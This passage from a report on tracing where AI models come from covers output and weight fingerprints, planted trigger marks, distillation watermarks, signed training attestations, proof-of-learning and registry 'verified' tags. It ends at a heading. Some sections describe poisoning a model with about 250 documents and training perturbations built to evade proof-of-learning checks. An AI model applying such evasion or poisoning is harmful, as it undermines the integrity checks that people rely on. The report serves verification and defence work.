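A tester who sees only a model's text can ask the same questions many times and compare how often each answer comes back. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues use this method to monitor online models. Their tool regularly samples replies to a fixed set of prompts and tests whether the mix of replies has shifted, which can happen if the provider changes the weights or stores them at lower precision. A shift is evidence that the service has changed, but it doesn't identify the new model or its parent. Text can also be insufficient to tell closely related models apart. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) compares features such as style and vocabulary, and reports that some pairs from the same family were easy to separate while others were barely distinguishable.

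Output probabilities contain more information than the output text. At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and software converts these scores into probabilities. Two models may both complete "The capital of Bhutan is" with "Thimphu" but rank different words second and third. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares two models' lists of the 20 most probable tokens for each of 250 prompts. For each prompt, it divides the number of tokens that appear in both lists by the number of distinct tokens across the two lists. Two lists of three tokens that shared two would score 2/4, or 0.5.

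This works even with only the top five tokens. A pair of models from the same lineage group scored higher than a pair from different groups 87% of the time. That is an AUROC of 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Internal activations are the numbers a model computes between its layers while processing a prompt. A tester normally needs the model's weights to read them. Even some methods that their inventors call behavioural use these activations. For example, *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) uses the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

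### REEF and the problem of convergence

If a tester has the weights anyway, activations can still help when somebody has changed the model's shape so much that a direct weight comparison fails. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, run two models on the same 200 examples and record the activations of one layer. The models may produce lists of different lengths, so REEF doesn't compare them directly. It builds a 200 × 200 table for each model showing how similarly that model represents each pair of examples, then computes the cosine between the two tables:

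```
K = X * X^T          L = Y * Y^T

                     sum of K_ij * L_ij
CKA = ---------------------------------------------
      sqrt(sum of K_ij²) * sqrt(sum of L_ij²)
```

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores how similar two models' activations are. The matrices X and Y hold those activations, with each column's average subtracted. Reordering the activations doesn't change the score. When Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with other models, its descendants scored 0.96 on average and unrelated models 0.24.

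In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven newer models and found a much smaller gap. Related pairs averaged 0.843 and unrelated pairs 0.718, and the two ranges overlapped.

Part of the problem is that when each example has thousands of activations, random lists of them are nearly at right angles to one another. Both tables then have large values on the diagonal, where each example is compared with itself, and values near zero elsewhere, so they look alike. With 200 examples and 8,192 random numbers for each, the score was 0.976. A standard correction reduced it to 0.001.

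The correction did not solve the problem for real models. Unrelated pairs still had an average similarity of 0.646, compared with 0.801 for related pairs. Qwen3-1.7B was closer to Qwen2.5-7B, which Tang and colleagues count as unrelated, than to its own instruction-tuned version. In a separate test of the seven base models, the average corrected similarity was 0.69. Replacing the trained weights with random ones lowered it to 0.46, which suggests that training makes separate models more alike.

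REEF may still be useful for shortlisting possible sources. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran it on 34 models, REEF ranked the correct source first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21.

### Marks that an owner plants

The traits described so far arise unintentionally during training. An owner can also deliberately mark a model before release, for example by training it to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt.

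Suppose Saltmarsh had trained tern-7b to answer ten nonsense prompts with ten words, each drawn at random from a list of 1,000. An unrelated model guessing from the same list would have a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of getting all ten right. If heron-7b-chat gave all ten answers, similar training data would not plausibly explain the match unless the answers had leaked into that data. Saltmarsh would also have to show that it chose the words before seeing heron-7b-chat's replies. It could publish a hash of the ten answers when it released tern-7b and reveal the answers later.

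A planted mark can therefore be much stronger evidence than a general resemblance, but the developer has to plant it before releasing the model. Zhang and colleagues note that planting one requires extra training, can harm the model's abilities and doesn't help identify copies that are already public. Other developers may also remove the mark, deliberately or by accident. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey that found no scheme that reliably survived fine-tuning and pruning (deleting some of the weights). So a missing mark is only weak evidence that a model is independent.

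A mark also identifies whoever planted it, who may not be the original developer. Fenmoor could fine-tune tern-7b into heron-7b-chat, plant its own mark and use it to correctly recognize later copies, but the mark would not show that Fenmoor created the tern-7b weights.

Some unplanned traits can identify a model almost as a planted mark would. One example is the way the model in the Llama3-V dispute read bamboo-strip characters, since an independent model was unlikely to learn to read them in the same way.

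The order of the training data can serve a similar purpose. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) found that language models remember text from late in training better, and that they also retain detectable traces of the finer order. A developer that logged the order can test whether a suspect model's memory of those texts follows it. A model trained on the same texts in an unrelated order should not show the pattern, so the test can help distinguish a model derived from the developer's model from one that was only trained on the same data. Most output comparisons cannot make this distinction.

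### VAIL's method and the Nemotron study

VAIL, the company that worked with Cisco on the August 2026 study of model origins, computes its fingerprints from logits. It runs a model on fixed input tokens and uses the logits to build a linear approximation of the model's behavior. The fingerprint is the list of magnitudes of the approximation's eigenvalues, which describe how strongly the approximation stretches or shrinks certain directions. Comparing two fingerprints gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

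Chang and colleagues give only this outline of the method, so VAIL's half of the study is harder to repeat than Cisco's, which used the open-source Model Provenance Kit. VAIL also has a commercial interest in the subject. The podcast Resilient Cyber describes VAIL's business as verifying which model is running in a customer's systems.

Chang and colleagues asked whether the Nemotron models that Nvidia built on Qwen weights still resemble Qwen models. They treated Nvidia's documentation as ground truth and sorted the Nemotron models into groups built on Qwen, on Nvidia's own weights and on Meta's Llama. VAIL's catalog of 1,159 models contained 46 Nemotron models, and Cisco's catalog of 184 contained 37.

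Enrichment is the average share of Qwen models among a Nemotron model's nearest neighbours in the catalog (100 neighbours for VAIL, 15 for Cisco), divided by Qwen's share of the whole catalog. A value of 1 means that Qwen models appear among the neighbours as often as they would by chance. For the Qwen-based group in VAIL's catalog, enrichment was 28.1% / 14.9%, or 1.89.

| Starting weights | VAIL, from outputs: Qwen share (enrichment) | Cisco, from weights: Qwen share (enrichment) |
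|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28.1% (1.89) | 20.9% (1.74) |
| Nvidia's own | 20.4% (1.37) | 11.9% (0.99) |
| Llama | 3.9% (0.26) | 0.0% (0.00) |
| All Nemotron models | 21.7% (1.46) | 15.3% (1.27) |

The 95% confidence intervals for the Qwen-based group were 1.53 to 2.24 for VAIL and 1.46 to 2.02 for Cisco, both above 1. For all Nemotron models together, VAIL's interval was 1.15 to 1.76, but Cisco's was 0.99 to 1.56, which just includes 1, the value for no enrichment. The result is therefore strongest for the 27 and 22 models that Nvidia documents as Qwen-based, and the estimates of 1.89 and 1.74 do not apply to Nemotron as a whole.

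Chang and colleagues also tested whether the order of the three groups could be due to chance by shuffling the models among the groups 100,000 times for each method. Judging by the p-values, a shuffle produced an ordering at least as strong as the real one once for VAIL and never for Cisco. Google's models, which have no documented Qwen weights, had exactly the expected share of Qwen neighbours in VAIL's catalog, and Meta's had a far smaller share. Qwen's popularity alone therefore doesn't explain the pattern.

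The effect is modest for any single model, though. In Cisco's neighbourhoods of 15, the Qwen-based group had about three Qwen neighbours on average, compared with about two expected by chance. In VAIL's catalog, the Qwen share ranged from 0% to 54% for Qwen-based models and from 1% to 38% for those built on Nvidia's own weights. A Qwen share of 25% would therefore not be enough to tell which group a Nemotron model belonged to.

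The confidence intervals are probably too narrow as well, because several models are variants from the same series. They also don't account for how each company chose its catalog.

### Why Nvidia's own models looked closer to Qwen by behaviour

The models that Nvidia trained from its own starting point had almost exactly the expected share of Qwen neighbours when compared by weights, but a larger share when compared by behaviour (20.4%, against Qwen's 14.9% share of the catalog).

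Nvidia has documented using Qwen models to produce synthetic training data. A model trained on such data could pick up some of Qwen's behaviour without containing any of Qwen's weights, which would produce this pattern. Chang and colleagues mention this possibility but say they cannot distinguish it from differences between the catalogs or between the fingerprints, or from chance.

The choice of Nemotron models doesn't account for the whole difference. The two companies tested the same nine Nemotron models, and VAIL tested one more. Even if that extra model had the group's highest published share, 38%, the other nine would still average 18.4%. However, nine models is a small sample, and each method compared them with a different catalog.

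The present study compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it supports an association with Qwen but not a cause. A more convincing, controlled experiment would be to train two models from the same random starting weights, one with Qwen-written data and one with similar text from another source, and see whether only the first became more similar to Qwen.

### Image generators and LineagePrint

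A tester may have only a few images from an unknown source. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes LineagePrint, a method for this situation. It starts with a network already trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. It keeps the features that best separate known generators and averages them over a set of images, which removes much of the variation caused by what the images show.

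In the main test, LineagePrint had fingerprints of 12 registered generators and had to recognize when a set of images came from one of 29 others. With sets of eight images, the AUROC was 0.89, averaged over ten kinds of processing such as compression and blurring. With a single image, it was only 0.63.

These results depend on careful calibration. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, LineagePrint flagged 66% of the sets from unregistered generators and falsely flagged 2% of the others. False alarms rose to 35% when the reference images had not gone through the same processing as the test images. An image from a social network should therefore be compared with reference images that have also passed through that social network.

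LineagePrint attributed lightly modified models and merges to their base in 551 of 576 sets, but it did so for models heavily fine-tuned for a particular style in only 1 of 360. Among fine-tunes of the image generator SDXL, it matched every set from DreamShaper-XL, which is lightly tuned, but none from Animagine-XL-3.1, which is tuned for anime. A failure to match is therefore poor evidence against descent when the suspect model has a strong style of its own.

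A match can also come from a component that can be replaced. Many image generators first compute a compressed picture, which a decoder turns into pixels. When Chen and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the decoder from version 2.1, LineagePrint attributed all 24 sets of images to version 2.1, although the rest of the model was unchanged. Resolution also affected attribution, and none of the sets that SDXL generated at 512 pixels was still attributed correctly.

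For these reasons, they advise registries to store one fingerprint for each base model at each image resolution, and to record which decoder a model ships with. A registry of language models would probably need similar details, such as the prompts and numerical precision. Wu and colleagues found that four-bit quantization alone reduced a model's similarity to its original to between 0.82 and 0.85, barely above 0.81, the similarity they measured between Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-tuned version.

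### Four explanations for similar outputs

If two models behave unusually alike, descent is only one possibility:

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited weights | One developer started from the other's checkpoint | A weight comparison, or a secret trigger |
| Distillation | One developer trained on the other model's answers | A watermark in those answers, or training logs |
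| Shared data | Both trained on the same texts | Dataset records, and comparison with other models trained on those texts |
| Similar training goals | Both trained for the same tasks | Comparison with independent models trained for those tasks |

In an example of shared data from Wu and colleagues, three Pythia models that their developers trained separately on identical data had an average similarity of 0.48. Three fine-tunes and their documented bases averaged 0.39, and pairs with no documented relationship averaged 0.22. After a correction for shared vocabulary, the first two figures were almost equal, at 0.35 and 0.33.

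The comparison makes fine-tunes look less like their parents than they usually are, because DeepSeek had retrained all three fine-tunes extensively on answers from its R1 model. The ordinary fine-tune of Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.81. But the effect of shared data seems real, because it also appeared in other organizations' models trained on the same text collection, including one with a very different architecture.

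Wu and colleagues also tried to find the documented bases of five R1-trained models among 33 candidates. The correct base ranked in the top two every time but first only once. The method can narrow a search to a few candidates, which a weight comparison can then test.

Similar training goals are harder to isolate, because models with the same goals often share data too. The tests with random weights show that training brings models closer together, but not whether the data or the task is responsible. The evidence is clearer for image models. In a controlled fine-tuning experiment in LineagePrint, the base model explained 61% of the variation in the forensic features and the style explained 24%. With features from CLIP, a model that captures what a picture shows, the proportions were roughly reversed. A tester who used CLIP features could therefore group anime models together even if they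 had different base models.

### Looking for distillation

The most reliable evidence of distillation may come from a watermark that the teacher's owner added in advance. To watermark text, software uses a secret key to make some tokens slightly more likely than others, depending on the tokens before them. Readers don't notice, but a student trained on enough of this text can learn the same bias. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports that a test for this bias detected 96% to 100% of students distilled from several teachers, at a 5% significance level. At that level, the test would also flag about 5% of models that weren't distilled from the teacher, which is too many for scanning a whole hub. The test also can't detect distillation from a teacher whose owner never added a watermark.

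Without one, the tester has to compare the suspect with models whose history is known. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study of distillation, trained 50 small Llama models on reasoning written by a Qwen model and 50 on reference answers. Looking at one training example at a time did not reveal which models had learned from Qwen, but combining the evidence from many examples separated the two groups perfectly.

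This is encouraging, but the task was fairly easy. The independent models had learned from reference answers rather than another model's reasoning, so the test may have detected exposure to that general style of reasoning rather than to Qwen in particular. The tester also knew which base model and training procedure the suspects had used, which an outsider often would not know.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) addresses part of this problem by comparing the student with its own base model before distillation, so any resemblance to the teacher that the base already had doesn't count as evidence. The method requires knowing the base, which a weight comparison or an accurate `base_model` entry would help identify first.

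The paper also warns that most leading models may already have been distilled from each other. Its controlled tests mainly use teachers and students from different American companies, where legal constraints limit distillation. If the warning is right, testers will struggle to find independent models for comparison, and a score that looks ordinary among today's models could still reflect distillation.

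### What this means for country-of-origin labels

Reuters reported in November 2026 that US officials were considering making companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). Congress was also working on a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Both plans depend on deciding which models are Chinese.

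The Reuters story lists Nemotron among American open-weight models. If the disclosure rule depended only on who published the model, a company could replace a Qwen model with a Nemotron model built on Qwen weights and have nothing to disclose. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models". Without a definition of origin, a reader cannot tell whether Airbnb would count such a Nemotron model as U.S.-origin.

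Counting every influence would create the opposite problem. If learning from another model's outputs counted toward a model's nationality, some Chinese models would be partly American, assuming US officials are right to accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models. Nvidia's own-weight models might also be partly Chinese because of their synthetic data.

A disclosure rule would be clearer if it asked separately for the publisher, the starting weights, any teacher models and the company that runs the system. Officials could then use fingerprints to decide which disclosures to question. Cisco says fingerprints provide "evidence for further inquiry, not automatic proof of risk".

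Output fingerprints are too imprecise to determine the label on their own. At least one Nemotron model that Nvidia documents as Qwen-based had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours in VAIL's catalog, so an inspector relying on that test would have wrongly concluded that it wasn't based on Qwen.

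## Signed statements about how a model was trained

Fingerprints are indirect evidence that investigators collect after a model is finished. A developer can also create evidence during training by having a computer system sign a statement of which files went into the run and which file came out. Security engineers call this an attestation. Software companies already use attestations to record how they build programs, and researchers are adapting them to models.

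### What a build attestation contains

Developers usually turn source code into a finished program by running an automated "build" on a server. An attestation about a build has two layers. The outer layer follows the *Statement layer specification* from in-toto, an open-source framework for signed claims about software. It gives the type of claim and the hash of each file the statement is about. Software matches statements to files only by hash, so a statement still applies to a file after the file is renamed.

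The inner layer holds the claim itself. For claims about how someone made a file, SLSA, a set of rules for securing software builds, defines these main fields:

- `externalParameters`: the settings chosen by whoever requested the build
- `resolvedDependencies`: the files that the build used, usually with an address and a hash for each
- `builder.id`: the platform that ran the build
- `metadata`: an ID for the run, with its start and finish times

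SLSA requires only a "best effort" at listing every input file, even at its highest level, so a valid statement can omit a file. The `builder.id` field stands for everything the reader has to trust, including the platform's software and hardware and the people who run it.

SLSA's *Build* rules define levels of protection. Level 1 requires a statement, but it may be unsigned and is "trivial to bypass or forge". At Level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs the statement. At Level 3, the platform also keeps its signing key away from the steps the developer wrote. Without that protection, a training script might be able to read the key and sign a statement about a run that never happened.

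### A chain from dataset to fine-tune

Suppose that Saltmarsh and Fenmoor both publish attestations for the invented models. The hashes below show only the first eight characters:

```
Statement 1     signer: Saltmarsh's training platform
  output:       tern-7b          51ab09c4
  input:        tern-web-text    c07e62f8

Statement 2     signer: Fenmoor's training platform
  output:       heron-7b-chat    9f2c7a41
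  inputs:       tern-7b          51ab09c4
                support-chats    e83d1b70
```

A customer hashes the file for heron-7b-chat, finds the statement that lists that hash as its output and checks the signature. One of the statement's inputs has the hash 51ab09c4, which is the output of Statement 1. The customer can follow signed statements from the fine-tune to Saltmarsh's web text without seeing either dataset. The chain ends there, because no statement lists the web text's hash, c07e62f8, as its output. The customer knows which file Saltmarsh's platform listed, but not who collected the text or where it came from.

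Without Statement 1, the customer could still download tern-7b and confirm that its hash matches the one in Statement 2, but they would have no signed account of how Saltmarsh made it. It would be worse if Statement 2 were missing or unsigned, because no signed statement would connect heron-7b-chat to tern-7b, and the customer would have to compare the two models' weights instead.

Honest developers can also break the chain. If Fenmoor converted tern-7b to another file format before training, the input would have a different hash from Saltmarsh's output, and the conversion would need its own statement. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest dividing the work at such points. Outsiders can check steps that always produce the same output, such as conversion, by repeating them and comparing hashes, so only the training has to rely on attestation.

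They also argue that in-toto and SLSA can describe only steps with a single parent. This seems too strong, because SLSA's list of inputs can have any number of entries and could include every parent of a merged model. Their point about incentives is harder to answer. A licence may require developers to keep their data confidential, or they may fear lawsuits if they disclose it.

### Who signs the statement

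In the simplest arrangement, Fenmoor writes the statement and signs it with its own key. A customer can then prove that Fenmoor made the claim, and Fenmoor can't quietly change it later. That would help in a contract dispute, but the signature would still be valid if Fenmoor had left a dataset out of the statement.

A separate build service, such as a cloud platform that runs the training job, is better placed to sign because it can record the inputs itself, so Fenmoor's staff can't edit the list afterwards. But the service may be able to record only which files the job fetched. As with automatic capture in a company registry, this doesn't prove that the job trained on them. The script could have just copied a finished model into the output folder. To rule that out, the statement has to include the hash of the training code, and somebody has to read that code.

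The service may also be compromised. In early 2026, attackers got into the automated release system of LiteLLM, a widely used AI software package, and published a version that stole login credentials. Cesarano and Monperrus use the case to show that a compromised build system can issue valid signatures for malicious files. In their view, in-toto and SLSA move the problem of trust from the file to whoever attests to it.

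Secure hardware reduces the need to trust the operator. The processor encrypts a program's memory so that the rest of the machine can't read it. The hardware also signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and anyone can trace that signature to the manufacturer (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). The protection can extend to NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the training.

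A measurement taken at launch doesn't cover data that the program reads later, so the program has to hash its inputs and outputs too. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes a system that does this for large generative models, using a type of hash that software can update as it processes a dataset. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) combined secure hardware with public logs and tried their prototype on two small jobs, fine-tuning the language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. They also cite a system that fine-tuned models such as Llama 2 in secure hardware with less than 10% overhead.

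The reader still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Atlas assumes that the hardware has no known flaws, and it doesn't defend against physical attacks. The lack of physical protection is a large gap for claims about training, because the company making the claim may own the machines. TEE.fail, an attack cited in *PAL\*M*, broke this kind of protection by tapping the connection between processor and memory.

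Even flawless hardware can confirm only that a program read a file with a certain hash, not that the file contains only licensed text. Spoczynski and colleagues therefore list developers who misdescribe their inputs among the threats to the system.

### AI bills of materials

A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's components. CycloneDX, from the software-security group OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, began as formats for software inventories. According to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), both now also cover models, datasets, frameworks, configurations and provenance. An inventory for heron-7b-chat could list tern-7b, the customer-support chats and the training library that Fenmoor used.

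Such lists are useful when someone finds a problem in a shared component. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, which developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus write that nobody could automate the withdrawal because no software connected the dataset to its descendants. If every developer had published an accurate inventory, investigators could have searched the inventories for LAION-5B by name or hash.

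An inventory can be a valid document even if the developer left out a dataset or named the wrong parent model. Hashes and a signature don't show that Fenmoor used the listed files in training.

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* describes kBs-aibom, a tool that marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved and points to the evidence for it. These labels matter when software compiles an inventory from hub records, because readers should be able to see which entries are predictions. Ajibode and colleagues, for example, propose using their classifiers to help fill in AI bills of materials.

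### An individual proposal for the whole chain

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed statements that runs from a model's training data to each answer it gives. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted the draft on 31 March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft is an individual's proposal, not an IETF standard, and that version expired on 2 October.

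The first statement covers the training data. The developer hashes each document, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until a single value remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the developer signs the final value, called the root. To show later that a document was in the collection, the developer reveals the other hashes needed to recompute the root from that document. For the 15 million documents in Sharif's example, about 24 hashes are enough, because doubling the collection adds only one hash.

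Further statements cover the weights, any quantized copy and the running service, and each includes the hash of the previous statement. The service also signs every answer. If Fenmoor sold access to heron-7b-chat without releasing its weights, a customer could follow the hashes from an answer back to the signed description of the data.

The draft's format for signing weights has fields for the training data and the training run, but none for the parent of a fine-tuned model. Fenmoor could therefore complete the chain for heron-7b-chat without mentioning tern-7b.

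The sample data statement also includes the line `"all_licensed": true`. Even when signed, this is a logged claim, as is a field that reports zero suspicious documents.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends a more gradual approach in its guidance on signing models. Developers begin by signing the finished files, then link signatures across the steps of development, and later add structured attestations that software can check against a company's rules.

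### Can anyone repeat the training?

An outsider could repeat the training instead of relying on the signer. For a large model, this would cost roughly as much as the original run, and rounding differences would probably produce different weights anyway. A change of hardware can also alter the results, as *Hawkeye* (2026) notes, so a mismatch doesn't show that the developer lied.

Proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021, addresses both problems by repeating short pieces of the training run. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it, the developer periodically saves the weights and records which data the model saw. A checker starts from one saved checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and accepts the result if the new weights are close enough to the saved ones.

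According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a check of this kind has to establish that running the declared training produces the claimed result, and that it is infeasible to invent a matching declaration without doing that training. The second is harder to establish, because a forger doesn't have to train in the normal way and only needs to find a set of checkpoints and data that passes the test.

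The allowance for honest rounding differences gives a dishonest developer room to cheat. Rounding differences build up between checkpoints, so a checker who reruns longer stretches of training has to accept a larger gap. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measured the effect by adding small changes during training that pushed a model towards wrong answers on 100 selected examples. They kept the changes small enough to pass a distance check modelled on proof-of-learning.

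When the check covered every step separately, none of the attacks on the language model Qwen3-4B succeeded. With checkpoints 100 steps apart, 13% succeeded, and with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, all did. For an image classifier, 60% of the attacks succeeded even with a checkpoint at every step. Su and colleagues were promoting a rival method and tested their own version of the distance check. Still, the pattern is a serious objection, because saving every step of a large run would take an enormous amount of storage.

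### Newer ways to check a training run

Su and colleagues' method compares gradients, the corrections calculated at each training step, instead of weights. They first measure how much gradients from honest training vary across different GPUs. A group of checkers then repeats randomly chosen pieces of the run and rejects any piece whose gradients differ by more than that. None of the tested attacks passed this check, even with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart.

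The checkers can still miss cheating in pieces they don't repeat. In the paper's example, a run of one million steps is split into 500 pieces, and the checkers might repeat 25. A developer who cheated in ten pieces would go undetected about 60% of the time. Su and colleagues therefore propose that developers pay a deposit, which they lose if caught.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that checks the run from the developer's computer during training. At every step, it records hashes of the data and compact measurements of the weights, and it links the records so that nobody can later edit one unnoticed. It also repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. If the developer discloses enough about the run, the record can help show that a particular text was not in the training data, which a Merkle proof of inclusion can't do.

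Rerunning 1% of training steps gives a 95% chance of catching a developer who cheats in 300 steps, but less than a 10% chance if the developer cheats in only ten, assuming that rerunning a step reliably exposes any cheating in it. Liu and Sharma's main tests spread the cheating evenly over the run. Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a language model. These documents could fit into a few batches of training data, although they might work less well when so concentrated.

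The method also relies on the developer being unable to forge the recording program's behaviour. This is probably its weakest point, because in the fast version that Liu and Sharma tested, deliberately scrambled code protects the program on a machine that the developer controls.

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust such a program. They let a developer prove, without revealing the weights or data, that a precisely defined calculation took place. The checker relies on the mathematics rather than the developer's hardware, and can usually verify the proof quickly. Producing the proof is slow, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) shows in a review that includes VeriLoRA, a system for proving LoRA fine-tuning.

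| Work | Largest model | What was trained | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | 4 billion weights | About 25 million weights in the cost test | 14.3% more computing, with 5% of the run checked |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion weights | The whole model | Up to 19% more time, with 1% of steps repeated |
| VeriLoRA, in Xia and colleagues | 13 billion weights | A LoRA adapter | About 2 to 4 minutes per step, or 1,000 times the step itself |

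At VeriLoRA's speeds, proving 1,000 steps of fine-tuning would take 34 to 69 hours on one GPU. Fenmoor could perhaps spend that long on a proof for heron-7b-chat if it had fine-tuned the model with LoRA. None of the three tests covers the full training of a seven-billion-weight model such as tern-7b.

The "proof of training" in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies to a finished checkpoint. The developer commits to the checkpoint, then proves how well it scores on text that an auditor chooses. This avoids the computation needed to prove each training step, but it provides no evidence of how the developer obtained the weights. The paper reports results for models with up to 13 billion weights.

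Checks on a run also depend on its starting point. If Fenmoor began with another company's checkpoint and described it as its own earlier work, every later training step could still pass the checks. A customer would need a statement about that checkpoint, or a weight comparison, to discover the copying.

### What EU law requires developers to document

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them. Providers must give regulators, on request, technical documentation on the model's design, training, data and test results. They must give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must also publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

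Sharif presents the IETF draft as a way to meet several requirements of the Act, listing Articles 12, 13, 15 and 50 but not Article 53. Articles 12, 13 and 15 set rules for high-risk AI systems, and Article 50 is mainly about telling people when they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content.

Article 53 doesn't require developers to sign these documents cryptographically or link them to a model's file hash. The training summary therefore gives the public only the developer's recorded claim. The EU's AI Office can also demand more information and evaluate the model itself.

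## Verification tags and approval statuses

The last line of the record for heron-7b-chat is `verification_status: verified`. A reader can't tell from it who checked the model, what they checked, or when. Registries and hubs use "verified" and similar words for at least five different findings, and only some of them help to establish where a model came from:

| What somebody found | What it reveals about origin |
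|---|---|
| A real organization controls the account | Who published the model |
| The model passed a test | Its parent, if the test compared the two models' weights; otherwise usually nothing |
| The model is ready for use | Nothing |
| A benchmark score is genuine | Nothing about how the developer made the weights |
| A signature matches the files | Who approved those exact files |

A customer who wants to know whether heron-7b-chat descends from tern-7b would learn nothing about that from four of the five.

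### Tags in MLflow

MLflow has no dedicated verification field, so teams use tags, which are name-value pairs that staff choose freely. MLflow's examples include `validation_status:pending` for a version still in testing, `validation_status:approved` for one ready to deploy, and `pre_deploy_checks: "PASSED"`. Whoever sets these tags doesn't have to name a test, a checker or a file hash.

According to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, a user needs only the general permission to update a registered model to set or delete its tags, including a tag that marks the model as rejected. The same permission lets them move an alias such as "champion" to another version. Deleting an alias requires a higher permission than deleting a tag.

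MLflow now also has roles with four levels of access, from reading to managing permissions, but none of them is a right to approve models. MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* explains that administrators can grant access to model versions separately from the models they belong to. A company could use this to stop the people who train models from editing versions later. It would still have to monitor registration, because whoever registers a version can supply its first tags.

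Other registries have different rules about who can change a model. Everyone with access to a Red Hat model registry can register, edit, deploy and delete the models in it. In Databricks' Unity Catalog, only the owner of a registered model can add a version to it, according to *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog*. However, the owner may well be the person who trained the model.

### Approvals that start a deployment

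Amazon's SageMaker does have a dedicated field, `ModelApprovalStatus`, which marks a version as pending, approved or rejected. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* explains that staff can choose the status from a menu, set it with a few lines of code, or build an automated pipeline that tests each version and sets the status according to the result. In AWS's example of a manual change, the code supplies only the version's identifier and the word "Approved". Staff who use the older version of the console can add an optional comment.

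If a team uses one of AWS's project templates, changing a version's status to approved starts its deployment, and changing an approved version to rejected deploys the latest version that is still approved. Staff have a good reason to keep the status accurate, because a mistake can put the wrong model in front of customers.

An automated approval is usually better evidence than a manual one, because the pipeline applies the same test every time and an auditor can read its code. Suppose Fenmoor's pipeline approves any model that answers at least 80% of a set of customer questions correctly. An "approved" status would then show that heron-7b-chat reached 80%, but not where the model came from, because a renamed copy of tern-7b that reached 80% would also be approved.

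AWS doesn't mention a file hash in its instructions. The approval applies to a version in the registry, and a reader has to find out separately which bytes that version contained when somebody approved it.

### Badges for organizations

The "Verified" badge on a Hugging Face organization's page applies to the account. In *Organization Verification*, a thread on the company's forum, abdusahmbzuai asked how to get a badge, and pierric of Hugging Face replied that staff checked organizations by hand. Another user, nan, then complained that other people had registered nan's organization and were using its logos. Pierric explained that anyone can create an organization under any name, and that the badge shows an organization is who it claims to be. The account nan seemed to mean, jina-ai, had no badge.

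A later reply in the thread describes a more automatic process. The organization enters its internet domain in its settings and gets the badge if its members have email addresses at that domain. According to Hugging Face's *Managing organizations*, in 2024 the same setting also let any user with a matching email address join the organization.

The badge is useful evidence about the publisher, which is one part of a model's origin. A customer who finds heron-7b-chat under a verified Fenmoor account has good reason to think somebody at Fenmoor uploaded it. However, nobody examines the models before awarding the badge, and it isn't tied to any file hash. A model that a junior employee uploads tomorrow will appear under the same badge as one that Fenmoor's safety team spent months testing.

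### What happened to Hugging Face's verified flag

Hugging Face has also used "verified" for benchmark scores. In its older format, the uploader lists a model's scores in the model card, and each score can have the line `verified: true`. ND-CRANE's *Hugging Face Model Cards*, a guide to that format, explains that the line marks scores Hugging Face produced, not self-reported ones. A comment about the flag in Hugging Face's software library reads, "Automatically computed by Hugging Face, do not set."

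A model card is an editable text file, so the flag alone was presumably easy to fake. Hugging Face added a `verifyToken`, a signed string that its evaluation service derives from the score. If an uploader changed a score from 71 to 81, the token would no longer match. A bot opened pull requests proposing the token to publishers whose models already had verified scores. One of these, Hugging Face's *Add verifyToken field to verify evaluation results*, explains that the token would let the scores "remain listed as verified".

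The old `verified: true` flag now seems to be obsolete, though readers may still find it in old cards. In May 2026 the whole format was labeled "legacy" in the source code of Hugging Face's library. The service that produced the verified scores does not appear to be running either. In June 2026 its page, Hugging Face's *Evaluation on the Hub*, showed "Runtime error" next to both its evaluator and its leaderboards.

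### How Hugging Face marks scores now

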